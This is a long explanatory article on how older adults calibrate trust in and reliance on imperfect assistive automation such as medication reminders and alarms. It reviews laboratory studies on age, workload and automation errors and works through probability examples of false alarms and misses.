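# Trust calibration in older adults using autonomous assistive systems

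## What calibrated trust means when the user is the monitor

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an automated system, or reliance on it, matches how well the system performs in the case at hand. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the original design problem was to help operators of industrial systems decide when to rely on their tools. Older people now face a similar problem at home, with devices that remind them to take medicines, detect falls, help steer a car or a wheelchair, answer health questions and keep them company. They may have neither the training nor the nearby colleagues that a control-room operator usually has.

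An 80-year-old woman who lives alone might eat early and take her blood-pressure tablet at six, straight from the packet, so that her reminder device has no record of it. At eight, the device's speaker in her kitchen reminds her to take the tablet. If she does, she takes a double dose. She then presses a button to confirm, and the log shows one tablet, taken on time. Her daughter, who can read the log from another city, sees nothing wrong. A pharmacist might notice weeks later that the packet ran out a day early. Only the woman can catch the error that night, but she would have to remember what she did two hours earlier, and she has the device because she has trouble remembering such things.

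The user has no second monitor, meaning a relative, carer, professional or separate system that also watches for errors. Even a second monitor can miss them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, with a full crew aboard, drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, then ran aground. But the crew at least had the means to discover the error.

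### Trust, reliance and compliance

Most of the vocabulary comes from Lee and See's review, which defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system or person will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Researchers measure trust with ratings. Reliance is behaviour, either acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Compliance is the form of reliance in which someone acts because of the system's alarm or instruction. The woman who swallows the second tablet complies. If on another evening she takes no tablet because no message has come, she relies on the device in a narrower sense common in research on alarms, which is doing nothing as long as the system is silent. Compliance is how a false alarm (a report of an event that did not happen) causes harm, and a miss (a failure to report a real event) causes harm through this narrower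 kind of reliance.

Overtrust is trusting a system more than its performance warrants, and undertrust (Lee and See's word is "distrust") is trusting it less. Many writers describe the corresponding behaviour with terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is neglect or underuse, often caused by false alarms. Their third term, abuse, is when designers and managers automate a task without regard to how the change will affect the people involved, so that the human role becomes a by-product of the machine. This fits the kitchen speaker uncomfortably well, since nobody decided that an 80-year-old with a poor memory should be its error detector, and she has the job only because no one else is there.

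Complacency is checking a system too little because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that it appears when other work competes for attention. Lee and See describe how people who had several tasks and a highly reliable automatic system missed its failures, while people whose only task was to watch the system caught almost all of them. How often someone should check depends on how much effort a check takes and how often the system fails. Lee and See allow that someone who rarely checks a device that rarely errs may be dividing her attention sensibly.

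Trust that is right on average can still be wrong in a particular case. Suppose a smart speaker's clock is always right, but its record of which tablets the user has taken is poor. A single level of trust based on the device's average reliability will be too low for the clock and too high for the record. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for the ability to distinguish between a device's functions, and "temporal specificity" for the ability to follow changes in its performance from one moment to the next.

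### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

A questionnaire about trust may not reliably show who relies on a system too much. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that had correlated trust with dependence and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average, so more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more. In an earlier experiment, *Trust in automation. Part II*, by contrast, operators of a simulated process plant used the automatic controls they trusted, did the job by hand where they distrusted them, and monitored the controls less the more they trusted them.

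The two results may be compatible. Operators in the simulator could choose freely between automatic and manual control, so little kept them from acting on their trust or distrust. Other settings constrain people more. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust helps form an intention to rely on the system, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. Workload, time, effort and confidence in one's own ability all affect this process. A man may trust his alarm pendant completely and still leave it on the bedside table because the cord irritates his neck. The woman with the tablets may think poorly of her speaker but obey it because she cannot remember whether she has taken the tablet and has no other way to check.

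Self-confidence probably matters most for older users. Lee and See report that operators with low self-confidence tend to prefer the automatic controller, while those with high self-confidence and low trust prefer manual control. In one study of a navigation aid, the same errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The drivers who knew the streets could find their way without the aid.

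Even a questionnaire about complacency can wrongly predict who will miss failures. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the system's failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low.

### Telling right output from wrong

The behaviour that matters most for safety is whether a person accepts right output and rejects wrong output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance along these lines: the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect, and to act on the difference. A simple measure of it, discrimination, is

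$$D = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

Someone who accepts 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice has a discrimination of 30 percentage points. A perfect judge scores 100. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0, so the measure separates good judgement from a general tendency to follow or reject advice.

In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) used this measure, which they called "calibrated trust", with 61 community health workers in rural India. The workers, aged 29 to 57, read mock-ups of chatbot answers, half of them wrong, and said whether they would follow each one. On routine questions with a clear answer, they accepted 84.7% of the correct advice and 58.7% of the incorrect advice, a discrimination of 26 points. The results varied greatly with the tone of the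 advice. When the chatbot presented its advice as a fellow health worker's story, participants accepted 75% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, so discrimination was below zero. When it used the formal voice of the health department, they accepted 90.5% of the right answers and 9.1% of the wrong ones. These last four percentages each rest on only about ten to twenty answers, and saying that one would follow advice is not the same as following it. Participants liked the story version best by far and the official version least, so how much people like a system may be a poor guide to how well they judge it.

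Larger samples also show weak discrimination. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, including diagnoses of skin lesions, judgements of news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time and contradicted the person's own answer in about a third of cases. When the AI was right in these disagreements, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time and switched the other 20%, so discrimination was 14 percentage points. These figures imply that people ended up right in roughly 52% of the disagreements, whereas always switching would have made them right in roughly 62%.

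Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, broke the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagreed. Accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher than with AI advice alone, but the woman in the kitchen has no second person to fill that role.

A person who has some ability to tell right instructions from wrong ones can still do worse by using her judgement than by obeying every instruction. Suppose the only options are to take a tablet or not, so that refusing a wrong instruction always means doing the right thing. The person above, who accepts 90% of right instructions and 60% of wrong ones, receives 100 instructions from a system that is right 90 times. She accepts 81 of the 90 right instructions and refuses 4 of the 10 wrong ones, so she does the right thing 85 times. She would have done the right thing 90 times by always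 obeying, because 9 of her 13 refusals were mistakes. If the system is right only 60 times, she accepts 54 of the 60 right instructions and refuses 16 of the 40 wrong ones. She then does the right thing 70 times, 10 more than if she had always obeyed.

### When following a system pays

What should a person do who cannot tell good output from bad at all? Let the system be right with probability $s$ and the person, acting alone, with probability $u$. She follows the system in a share $f$ of cases and her own judgement in the rest. Since she cannot tell the cases apart, those in which she follows the system are no better or worse than the others, for the system or for her. Her chance of being right is then

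$$f s + (1 - f)u = u + f(s - u).$$

If $s$ is larger than $u$, every increase in $f$ helps, and she does best to follow the system always. If $s$ is smaller, she does best never to follow it. Mixing the two always gives a result in between. For a system that is right 90% of the time:

| User's accuracy alone | Never follows | Follows half the time | Always follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 92.5% | 90% |
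| 70% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

The first user loses 5 points by handing the decision over, while the second gains 20. They could be the same woman using the same device ten years apart.

When someone's memory has declined, relying more on the system may be the correct response to the change in her own accuracy, so heavier reliance is not in itself overtrust. If older people in an experiment follow wrong advice more often than younger people, that alone does not show that they rely too much. Researchers also need to know how well each group does without the system and how much correct advice each group rejects.

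Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) give a more general version of this argument in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Their baseline is the rule just derived, that without information about individual cases, a decision-maker can do no better than the better of the human alone and the AI alone. They split the shortfall from the best attainable result into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it the right number of times but on the wrong occasions. The usual practice of calling every acceptance of wrong advice "over-reliance" mixes the two and can produce contradictions. For example, a person who does better with an AI than alone, but worse than the AI alone, seems to rely on it too little, yet most of her errors may come from accepting its bad advice.

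The two losses also call for different remedies. If the woman misjudges how often her device errs, telling her its error rate could help. If she knows the rate but cannot spot the errors, she needs a way to check for them, which need not depend on her memory. For example, if today's compartment in her weekly pill box is empty, that is evidence that she took the tablet, even if she doesn't remember taking it.

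The simple rule treats every error as equally harmful, which is seldom true with medicines or cars. Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs for a similar reason. If the system is wrong 10% of the time and the user 30%, following the system does less harm overall as long as its typical error is less than three times as harmful as hers. For a user who is wrong only 5% of the time, the system's typical error must be less than half as harmful as her own. The rule also requires $s$ to be the system's accuracy for this person, in this home. An average from a manufacturer's tests may not apply to someone who sometimes takes tablets straight from the packet.

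### What changes with age, and what the person knows about it

In normal ageing, people process information more slowly and find it harder to divide attention between tasks. Working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds, declines, and recalling recent events tends to become harder. Vocabulary and accumulated knowledge are much better preserved, and people of the same age differ widely. A retired nurse of 80 may therefore be excellent at judging whether a chatbot's advice about a drug makes sense but unreliable about whether she took that drug at six o'clock. In the terms used above, $u$ and $D$ depend on both the person and the task.

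Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable cognitive decline beyond normal ageing in which people remain largely independent. Some people with the condition develop dementia, while others stay stable or later score in the normal range again. People with mild cognitive impairment may well live alone and manage their own devices, although they are already less accurate on tasks that need memory. In dementia, which is most commonly caused by Alzheimer's disease, the decline is severe enough to interfere with independent living. As dementia advances, a person may no longer understand what a device is for, and a rating of their trust in it then means little.

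The reliance rule assumes that people know roughly how accurate they are, but many people with dementia do not. Clinicians call this lack of awareness of one's own deficits anosognosia. It is common in Alzheimer's disease and tends to worsen as the disease advances. It differs from denial because the person is not pushing away something she knows. Suppose her accuracy has dropped from 95% to 70% and she still believes it is 95%. Ignoring a reminder that is right 90% of the time then seems sensible to her, but it leaves her accuracy 20 percentage points lower than following the reminder would. This looks like undertrust of the device, but it comes from her mistaken belief about herself. Conversely, someone frightened by a diagnosis may underrate a memory that still works and defer to every message.

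Healthy people misjudge themselves too. Lee and See mention an experiment in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automatic system that exactly duplicated their performance.

Loneliness is distinct from both cognition and isolation. Isolation means having few contacts, while loneliness is the felt lack of wanted company, which a person can have in a busy care home or be free of in a remote cottage. Isolation affects calibration by removing the second monitor, since fewer people visit and notice the extra tablet. Loneliness may change what someone wants from a device, and so how readily she questions one that is pleasant to talk to.

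### Are older people more trusting?

Many people believe that older people trust too easily. Bailey and Leon (2019), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of age-related differences in trust*, combined 38 independent data sets and found older adults more trusting than young adults, with an overall effect of g = 0.22. Here, g is the difference between the two groups' average scores, measured in units of the spread within the groups. Bailey and Leon call this effect moderate, though by the usual convention it is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen older adult would be more trusting than a randomly chosen young adult about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

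Older adults were more trusting than younger adults when the signs of trustworthiness were neutral (an effect of 0.31) or negative (0.33). When the signs were positive, the effect was 0.15 and the age groups did not reliably differ. This pattern looks more like weaker discrimination between trustworthy and untrustworthy people than a general rise in trust, although the effects are too small to be sure. Ratings and behaviour again differed when the signs were neutral, as older adults reported more trust but did not act more trustingly. When the signs were negative, they reported more trust and acted more trustingly, whether or not money was at stake.

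Most of this research is about trust between people, and Lee and See give several reasons why it may not transfer to machines. Trust between people depends heavily on the other person's motives, such as loyalty and goodwill. A machine has no motives, though users may credit it with some once it speaks. Trust between people is also mutual, because each person knows the other is judging them. In one experiment they describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they took to be another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants' willingness to hand over to the supposed operator depended on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared. When they believed they were handing over to a machine, this no longer mattered, and their trust in it better predicted whether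 they handed over.

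## Laboratory experiments on age, workload and automation errors

Bailey and Leon found that older adults trust other people slightly more than young adults do, but this does not show how they treat a machine that makes mistakes. To study that, psychologists give younger and older volunteers the same task, with an automatic aid that is wrong at a fixed rate, and record how each group copes with the errors. In some of these experiments older people were easier to mislead, in several there was no difference, and in at least one the older participants seem to have depended on the aid less. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how busy the participants were, how much time they had and how the experimenter defined reliance.

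### Two tasks or three

One experiment that did find an age difference used a simulated cockpit. In a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), Vincenzi and Mouloua describe having 12 young adults and 12 older adults handle a tracking task, fuel management and system monitoring at the same time. An automatic system did the monitoring, but participants still had to notice when it failed. Ho, Kiff and colleagues report in *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users* that both age groups were poor at catching failures when the system was highly reliable, and that the older adults missed more of them.

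Vincenzi and Mouloua used three tasks because their earlier experiment, with one or two, had found no effect of age. Hardy and colleagues (1995) also found none in a flight simulation with two tasks. Ho and colleagues concluded from this pattern that age differences in reliance require high workload. They reasoned that the same task generally takes an older person more effort, and that checking an aid is a further task. An older person with two tasks may have enough attention left to check the aid, but with a third they may not, and then going along with the aid is the easiest way to keep up.

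The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. With 12 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only very large differences, so a null result is weak evidence that there is no difference. A significant difference with three tasks and a non-significant one with two also do not prove that the third task was responsible. Proving that would require a single experiment that varied the workload.

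In 2011, McBride, Rogers and Fisk had younger and older adults do two tasks at once, at one of three levels of workload, with an aid that was right 70% of the time. Textor (2020) describes the tasks in *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults’ Performance*. One was an unaided visual search under time pressure, and the other came with a simple alerting system that people had to watch closely. Heavier workload worsened performance in both age groups. It also made the younger adults comply more with the aid, even when complying was a mistake, whereas the older adults complied and relied at fairly high rates whatever the workload. This doesn't fit the idea that high workload opens a gap between the age groups, since the younger adults behaved more like the older adults as workload rose. Perhaps even the lightest workload was heavy for the older participants,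 in which case "high workload" has to be defined relative to the person.

In a laboratory experiment on office-type work, *Measuring Cognitive Workload in Automated Knowledge Work Environments* found that automation reduced workload. The reduction was smaller when the task was complex, and it did not vary with participants' age.

### Checking often and still being misled

Experiments also disagree about the direction of the age difference. In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) had people run a simulated warehouse with an automatic alerting system, and older adults complied with and relied on the system somewhat more than younger adults did. In Johnson's earlier thesis, *Type of automation failure* (2004), participants monitored a radar screen and a set of engine gauges, with an aid for the gauges that was right 80% of the time. Mayer and colleagues report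 that older adults in that experiment depended on the aid less than younger adults did. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, cites the same thesis as evidence that older adults are as willing as younger adults to use automation if it is reliable enough to reduce their workload. In the thesis abstract, Johnson attributes the age difference in reliance to perceived workload and reports no age difference in trust.

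The choice of measure could produce this kind of confusion. Sanchez counts checking the aid against another source of information as non-reliance, so a person who checks constantly scores as relying little, whether or not the checks help her. In Ho's simulation of a medication schedule, older users monitored the system at least as much as younger ones but still made more errors because of the system. Ho and colleagues suggest that people with poor working memory have to keep looking up values because they forget them. If so, the same older users would seem wary when measured by how often they check and complacent when measured by how many errors they miss.

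### Misses, false alarms and slow adjustment

The designers of an alarm system can usually trade misses for false alarms by moving the threshold at which it sounds. Let the event it watches for occur with probability $p$, and let the system sound with probability $h$ when there is an event and $f$ when there is none. Then

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)f}, \qquad P(\text{event} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-h)}{p(1-h) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

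Suppose a woman leaves her cooker on one evening in a hundred. A sensitive sensor detects 99% of these cases but also sounds on 5% of the other evenings. Only one alarm in six is then real, but the cooker has been left on in only about one of every 9,400 silent evenings. With a higher threshold, the sensor might detect 70% of the real cases and sound falsely on 0.1% of the other evenings. Then 88% of alarms are real, but the cooker has been left on in about one of every 330 silent evenings. With the sensitive sensor, she should check the cooker only when the alarm sounds. With the higher threshold, she can act on an alarm without checking first, but she should check the cooker before bed even if no alarm has sounded.

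Sanchez tested whether people make this adjustment. Sixty younger and 60 older adults operated a simulated harvesting vehicle, performing a tracking task by hand while an imperfect automatic system warned of obstacles. They could press the space bar to check for obstacles themselves, so the experimenters could see who checked during each alarm or silence. The system missed obstacles for some participants and gave false alarms for others. These errors occurred either throughout the session, only in the first half, or only in the second half.

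Participants adapted to the kind of error their system made. According to Mayer and colleagues' summary, those whose system gave false alarms almost always relied on its silence and almost never complied with its alarms without checking. Those whose system missed obstacles did the reverse. Older adults adapted in the same direction, but later and less.

The more recent the errors, the lower participants rated the system's reliability and their trust in it. If two devices are each right seven times out of ten, users will tend to prefer the one that made its errors at the start over the one that made them at the end. Giving recent errors more weight is sensible if a device's accuracy changes over time, but otherwise the user is reacting to chance. Prior expectations seem to matter less in the long run. Mayer and colleagues found that different descriptions of the same system changed how much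 people depended on it, but the effect disappeared as they gained experience.

Maule and Sanford (1980) had found that older adults adjusted more slowly, or not at all, to differences in reliability in a simpler task. A meter showed that one of three machines had a fault, and participants had to find which. The first machine produced 60% of the faults, the second 30% and the third 10%. Ho and colleagues report that younger adults gradually learned to inspect the least reliable machine more often, while older adults did not. Inspecting the machines from least to most reliable finds a fault after 1.5 looks on average, compared with 2 in a random order, so the older participants may have had little reason to change their approach.

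*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* concerns the signals that show pedestrians what an automated vehicle is about to do. After repeated malfunctions, elderly participants still rated the signals as more trustworthy and useful than younger participants did, and they felt safer. However, in a driving-video experiment by Sanchez and colleagues, as described by Ho and colleagues, older adults' trust fell more than younger adults' when an aid's reliability dropped from 80% to 60%.

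If older people mainly need longer to learn how a system fails, the difference between age groups should shrink during an experiment. *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency* (Leidheiser, 2016) cites later work by Sanchez and colleagues in which it did. This is less reassuring for home use, because people learn about errors by encountering them. A laboratory aid that is wrong one time in five makes ten errors in fifty trials. A household device that is wrong once a month would take ten months to make as many, and its user would have to notice and remember each one.

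### Choosing which error to make

Johnson found that false alarms lowered trust more than misses did. Participants in both age groups performed worst overall with the system whose errors were mostly false alarms, although their dependence on the aid did not reliably differ between the types of error. Sanchez describes an experiment by Dixon and Wickens (2003) in which people flew a simulated drone with an aid that was right 67% of the time. When all its errors were false alarms, they detected fewer real system failures than people who had no aid. When all its errors were misses, they seem to have kept watching the gauges themselves, and so found fewer targets in another part of the task. Mayer and colleagues report a later finding that misses reduce only reliance (assuming all is well when the aid is silent), whereas false alarms also reduce compliance (responding when it gives an alarm).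 *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports that participants in an experiment with false alarms ignored the warning sounds whether the system's reliability was high or low.

However, whether people ignore an alarm that has often been false depends a good deal on whether they can check it. Sanchez points out that most studies that found this tendency gave participants no way to verify an alarm, so they could show distrust only by ignoring it. Participants who could check alarms seldom ignored them and instead spent time and effort verifying them.

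For an older person alone, a sensitive alarm seems the better choice when a false alarm is harmless and she can check it with one look, as with the cooker. The alarm prompts her to check, so she needn't remember to do so on quiet evenings. With a sensor that misses events, she has to remember to check regularly, which will be harder if she is slow to adjust or forgets. A sensitive alarm is not the better choice for the tablet reminder, because she can't verify it by looking unless the pills are in a compartment box, and obeying a false reminder means taking a second dose.

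### When the machine does more of the task

How much harm an error does also depends on how much of the work the person has handed over. Textor describes a common division of automation into four kinds. A reversing camera only gathers information, while a night-vision display that highlights a deer on the road also analyses it. A map application that proposes routes helps with the decision, and an aircraft's autopilot carries out the action. As automation takes over more of these stages, the user has less to do and performance tends to improve while all goes well, but the user also follows the task less closely. If the machine then fails, the user has to recognise the failure, work out the situation from scratch and act, perhaps with little time. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, from the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

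Older people seemed likely to do even worse, because picking up a task midway requires working memory. Textor tested this by having 43 younger and 40 older adults dispatch taxis. Participants had to find the closest taxi and customer on a map while also watching for a call sign. An aid either listed all the distances in no particular order, offered the three closest pairs in order, or named a single pair. It was wrong on 20% of trials. The table below shows the percentage of correct choices for both age groups combined in the low-workload condition, which had three taxis and three customers. The last column gives the average that these figures imply for an aid that is right 80% of the time.

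| What the aid showed | Aid right | Aid wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distances, unordered | 69.2% | 73% | 70% |
| Three best pairs | 78% | 75% | 77% |
| One pair | 87.5% | 64.3% | 83% |

Bad advice visibly harmed performance only when the aid gave a single answer. The effect was about the same in both age groups, but Textor had chosen the sample size to detect a large effect, so the study could have missed a modest age difference. The pattern disappeared with six taxis and six customers, and Textor suspects that the task had become too hard. Participants made more errors in this version but, oddly, did not rate it as more work.

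Participants also trusted the aid more when it made decisions. Their average trust rating was 40 out of 100 for the list of distances, 48 for the three pairs and 48 for the single pair. So they gave one of the highest ratings to the version whose failures harmed their performance most, though that version also helped them most.

Two related experiments support the idea that problems begin when the automation gives a single answer. In *The effect of individual differences in working memory in older adults* (Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2016), older adults did better with a higher degree of automation when it was right and no worse when it was wrong. Textor notes that the most automated version in that study was no more automated than the middle version in the taxi task. Leidheiser used a similar targeting game with 40 younger and 42 older adults, and compared a full list of distances with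 a list of the top three. When the aid was wrong, younger adults chose correctly 40% of the time with the full list and 44% with the short one, while older adults did so 39% and 44% of the time.

In the taxi task, people given a single suggestion did best overall, at 83%, which is a reason not to always show a shortlist. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 80%, so they must have rejected many of the wrong ones. On these figures, a single suggestion is the better choice unless a mistake made when the automation fails does more than about three and a half times as much harm as any other mistake. Such a large difference in harm is rare when choosing a taxi but may well occur when choosing a medication dose.

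Designers may be able to keep the benefit of a single answer with fewer drawbacks. Pak and colleagues advise them to make it clear whether the automation is correct and to help older users recover when it is not. Leidheiser suggests switching between more and less help so that users stay in practice. This is plausible for pilots, but an older person might well think a device that helps less on some days is broken.

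### Working memory as an explanation

The usual explanation for overreliance in old age is declining working memory. Ho and colleagues give two reasons. To judge an instruction, a person has to compare it with her own answer, which she may not be able to hold in mind. Checking the aid is also a task that competes for the same limited capacity. If this is right, people with lower working memory should suffer more when an aid fails.

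The tests have not supported this. In the study by Pak and colleagues, older adults with better working memory did better when the automation was right, but all the older adults did poorly when it was wrong, regardless of working memory. Leidheiser measured working memory by having people remember letters while doing sums. Older adults averaged 23 points out of 75 and younger adults 38. Among the older participants, the scores accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy with the full list and 11% with the short one. But when Leidheiser combined speed and accuracy into a measure of complacency, working memory explained only 1.3% of the variation beyond age, and age explained less than 1%. Textor found modest correlations between working memory and accuracy among younger adults in some conditions, and none among older adults.

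So working memory seems to help people do the task, but not to protect them much from the machine's mistakes. It is still too early to drop the explanation, for two reasons. First, the map stayed on the screen throughout, so anyone who doubted the aid could judge the distances by eye. At home, the facts an older person needs are often out of view, such as whether she took a tablet two hours ago. Second, recalling such facts depends on memory for recent events, which a test of holding letters in mind for a few seconds does not measure.

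The other feature is how long participants had to decide. Textor allowed younger adults 13 seconds for each choice and older adults 20. Leidheiser allowed 10 and 20, which is reasonable because older people respond more slowly. But Leidheiser's older participants took 10.2 seconds on average, so under the younger group's limit many of their trials would have ended before they answered. Leidheiser doubts that they traded speed for accuracy, because those who took longer were mostly no more accurate. That comparison doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had been rushed. In the flight simulations, participants had three tasks running at once and could not take an extra ten seconds. Time pressure may therefore account for much of what the literature calls workload, and older people with unlimited time to decide may be no easier to mislead than younger people.

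Leidheiser's accuracy figures also cast doubt on whether complacency was the main problem. With the shortlist, the younger adults were right on about 73% of trials overall and the older adults on about 67%. Always taking the aid's first suggestion, the pair it ranked best, would have scored roughly 80%, so both groups would have done better by relying on it more. The older adults' lower score came from trials where the aid was right. They chose correctly on 73% of these, compared with 80% for the younger adults, though this gap was not statistically reliable.

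### Healthy volunteers and harmless mistakes

The older people in these experiments were in good shape. Leidheiser recruited people aged 65 to 75. Half of those in the analysis had a postgraduate degree, and two thirds described their health as very good or excellent. Both Leidheiser and Textor excluded participants who did badly on the sums in the memory test. Such experiments provide little evidence about people who are 85 or have mild cognitive impairment, and if anything probably understate their difficulties.

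Leidheiser notes that the targeting game carried no penalty for mistakes and that people depend on an aid less when errors have serious consequences. Both age groups may therefore have been more careless than they would be with their own medicines. The experimenter also told participants beforehand that the aid was not perfect, a warning that may not appear on the packaging of a household device.

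Experiments with drones and taxis are also a poor guide to trust in household technology. Pak and Rovira (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, warn that results from other settings may not carry over to consumer products. They asked young adults, military personnel and older adults to rate their trust in automation in four consumer domains, varying its reliability and the stage of the task it handled. The ratings depended on the combination of these factors, so no single figure could describe how much more older people trust machines. Questionnaires about general attitudes predicted behaviour no better here than in the studies that Lee and See reviewed. Leidheiser's older participants scored higher than the younger ones on a scale of potential for complacency but did not behave more complacently.

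The experiments may differ most from ordinary life in how often the machines failed. An aid that is wrong one time in five keeps people alert, while Vincenzi and Mouloua's participants caught fewer failures when the automation was highly reliable. Ho and colleagues dispute the apparent implication that near-perfect devices are the most dangerous for unwary users. In their medication experiment, older adults under high workload relied too much on a system even when it was right only 65% to 90% of the time. They argue that if mediocre reliability does not make older users vigilant, designers gain nothing by settling for it, and an occasional uncaught error from an almost perfect system may be preferable.

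## Medication reminders that can be wrong

Taking medicines on time is an unusually clear case of reliance at home because a device gives an instruction, the person follows it or doesn't, and the instruction is occasionally wrong. In a laboratory study, *Age differences in trust and reliance of a medication management system* (Ho, 2005), younger and older participants followed a simulated medication schedule while a computer reminded them which medicine to take, when, and how much. The computer sometimes gave no prompt when a medicine was due and sometimes gave the wrong dose.

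In their summary, Ho and colleagues report that the older participants missed more medicines when no prompt came and took more of the wrong doses that the computer gave. These participants also trusted the system more, so their trust ratings were consistent with their behaviour in this experiment.

The problem was worse when the system was more reliable, but it was still common when the system was right only 67.5% of the time. At that rate, someone with four doses a day would get about nine missing or wrong prompts a week, enough that most people would return the device.

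Following a reminder system that is sometimes wrong can still be sensible for someone who would get even fewer doses right alone. But that person would do better by successfully checking the system's instructions. It is unclear why the older participants gained so little from watching the system, since they watched it at least as much as the younger participants did.

### Nothing to compare the instruction with

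Ho and colleagues attribute overreliance to weak memory and the extra work of checking, and both are easy to see with a medication regimen. Someone who knows she takes one white tablet in the evening will notice at once if the reminder lists two. Someone who remembers her regimen only vaguely has nothing to compare the reminder with, and she can't check it by rereading it.

In Ho's model, the user already has two tasks, and the machine helps with one of them. Checking the machine's instruction adds a third task, which can be hard. The user may have to find the prescription, remember that her doctor halved a dose last month, and work out whether the machine's figure reflects the change. Ho and colleagues argue that a person who does all this is less efficient than she would be without the machine. Obeying is easier and usually right, so she can do it without trusting the machine very much.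 As evidence that older people prefer less demanding strategies, Ho and colleagues cite a simulated yard sale experiment in which older sellers more often chose the strategy that didn't require comparing each offer with remembered ones.

A person who notices an error can lower her trust in the system, but if she takes the wrong dose without noticing, the episode looks to her like another success. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) adds two ways that weak working memory could do harm. It could make it harder to combine past failures into an up-to-date picture of the system, and harder to think of an alternative after noticing a failure. For example, a person may be sure that two tablets is wrong but not know the right number.

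The taxi and targeting experiments gave this explanation little support, but participants could see the map throughout, whereas a medication regimen is usually out of sight. If Ho and colleagues are right, displaying the regimen should reduce the errors.

A sheet with pictures of the medicines gives people something to compare an instruction with, the first thing missing in Ho's account. *Cost-effectiveness of a pictorial medication sheet for older adults with heart failure* describes a study by Hawkins and Firek (2014) of veterans who had heart failure and cognitive impairment, lived independently and took at least five medicines. Of the 36 who enrolled, 27 completed the study. The sheet doesn't help someone who knows what she should take at six but can't remember whether she took it.

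### Calling only when a dose is overdue

From March to July 2003, the engineering company Honeywell tested a monitoring system, the Independent LifeStyle Assistant, in the homes of eleven older people. Krichbaum (2004), in *Pilot Test of the Independent Lifestyle Assistant (ILSA) to Increase Elder Independence*, gives the trial's length as six months and describes the participants as over 65, living alone and able to look after themselves. Each had a relative with a computer who kept in regular contact. Sensors tracked movement around the home and access to medicines, and the relative received an alert if the person missed medication for a day.

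The system telephoned a client with a recorded reminder only if a window around the dose time passed with no sign that she had gone to her medicines. The designers wanted to reward clients for remembering by themselves, and clients had a reason to try because they intensely disliked the calls. Krichbaum reports that the number of reminders fell significantly over the trial. Honeywell also monitored the clients for two weeks after switching the reminders off. Those who had responded to the scheme tended to keep remembering, though the sample was too small for a statistical conclusion.

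Ho and colleagues treat some clients' complaints as cases of perceived unreliability, in which the system did what its designers intended but the user thought it had failed. One woman complained that the system had reminded her to take a medicine she had taken half an hour earlier. She had taken it one minute outside the time window. Another client objected that the system had not noticed a change in her routine, which Honeywell had never designed it to do. At least one client said she did not trust it.

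That seems too lenient. The first woman's dose was no longer due, so the call was a false alarm by the definition used here, even if the specification allowed it. If she had followed it, she would have taken the medicine twice. Her complaint is a sign that she is good at telling correct reminders from false alarms.

Selective calling has another consequence that is easy to overlook. Let $q$ be the share of evenings on which she forgets her dose, and $r$ the share of doses taken that the system fails to credit, because she took the tablet from another packet or a minute too early. If the system calls whenever it has no dose on record, then

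$$P(\text{dose still due} \mid \text{call}) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,r}.$$

The table shows the result when the system fails to credit 5% of the doses she takes.

| Evenings forgotten, out of 100 | Correct calls | False calls | Share of calls that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 3 | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 69% |
| 2 | 2 | 4.9 | 29% |

The sensor is equally good in every row. As the woman's memory improves, correct calls become rarer but false ones continue, so a scheme that successfully trains people to remember will leave them with mostly false calls. A person who forgets on 40 evenings in 100 should usually act on a call, but one who forgets on only 2 should assume that she has taken the tablet unless she finds evidence that she hasn't. If her memory then declines over some years, the calls will become more reliable again, and she may be slow to realise it.

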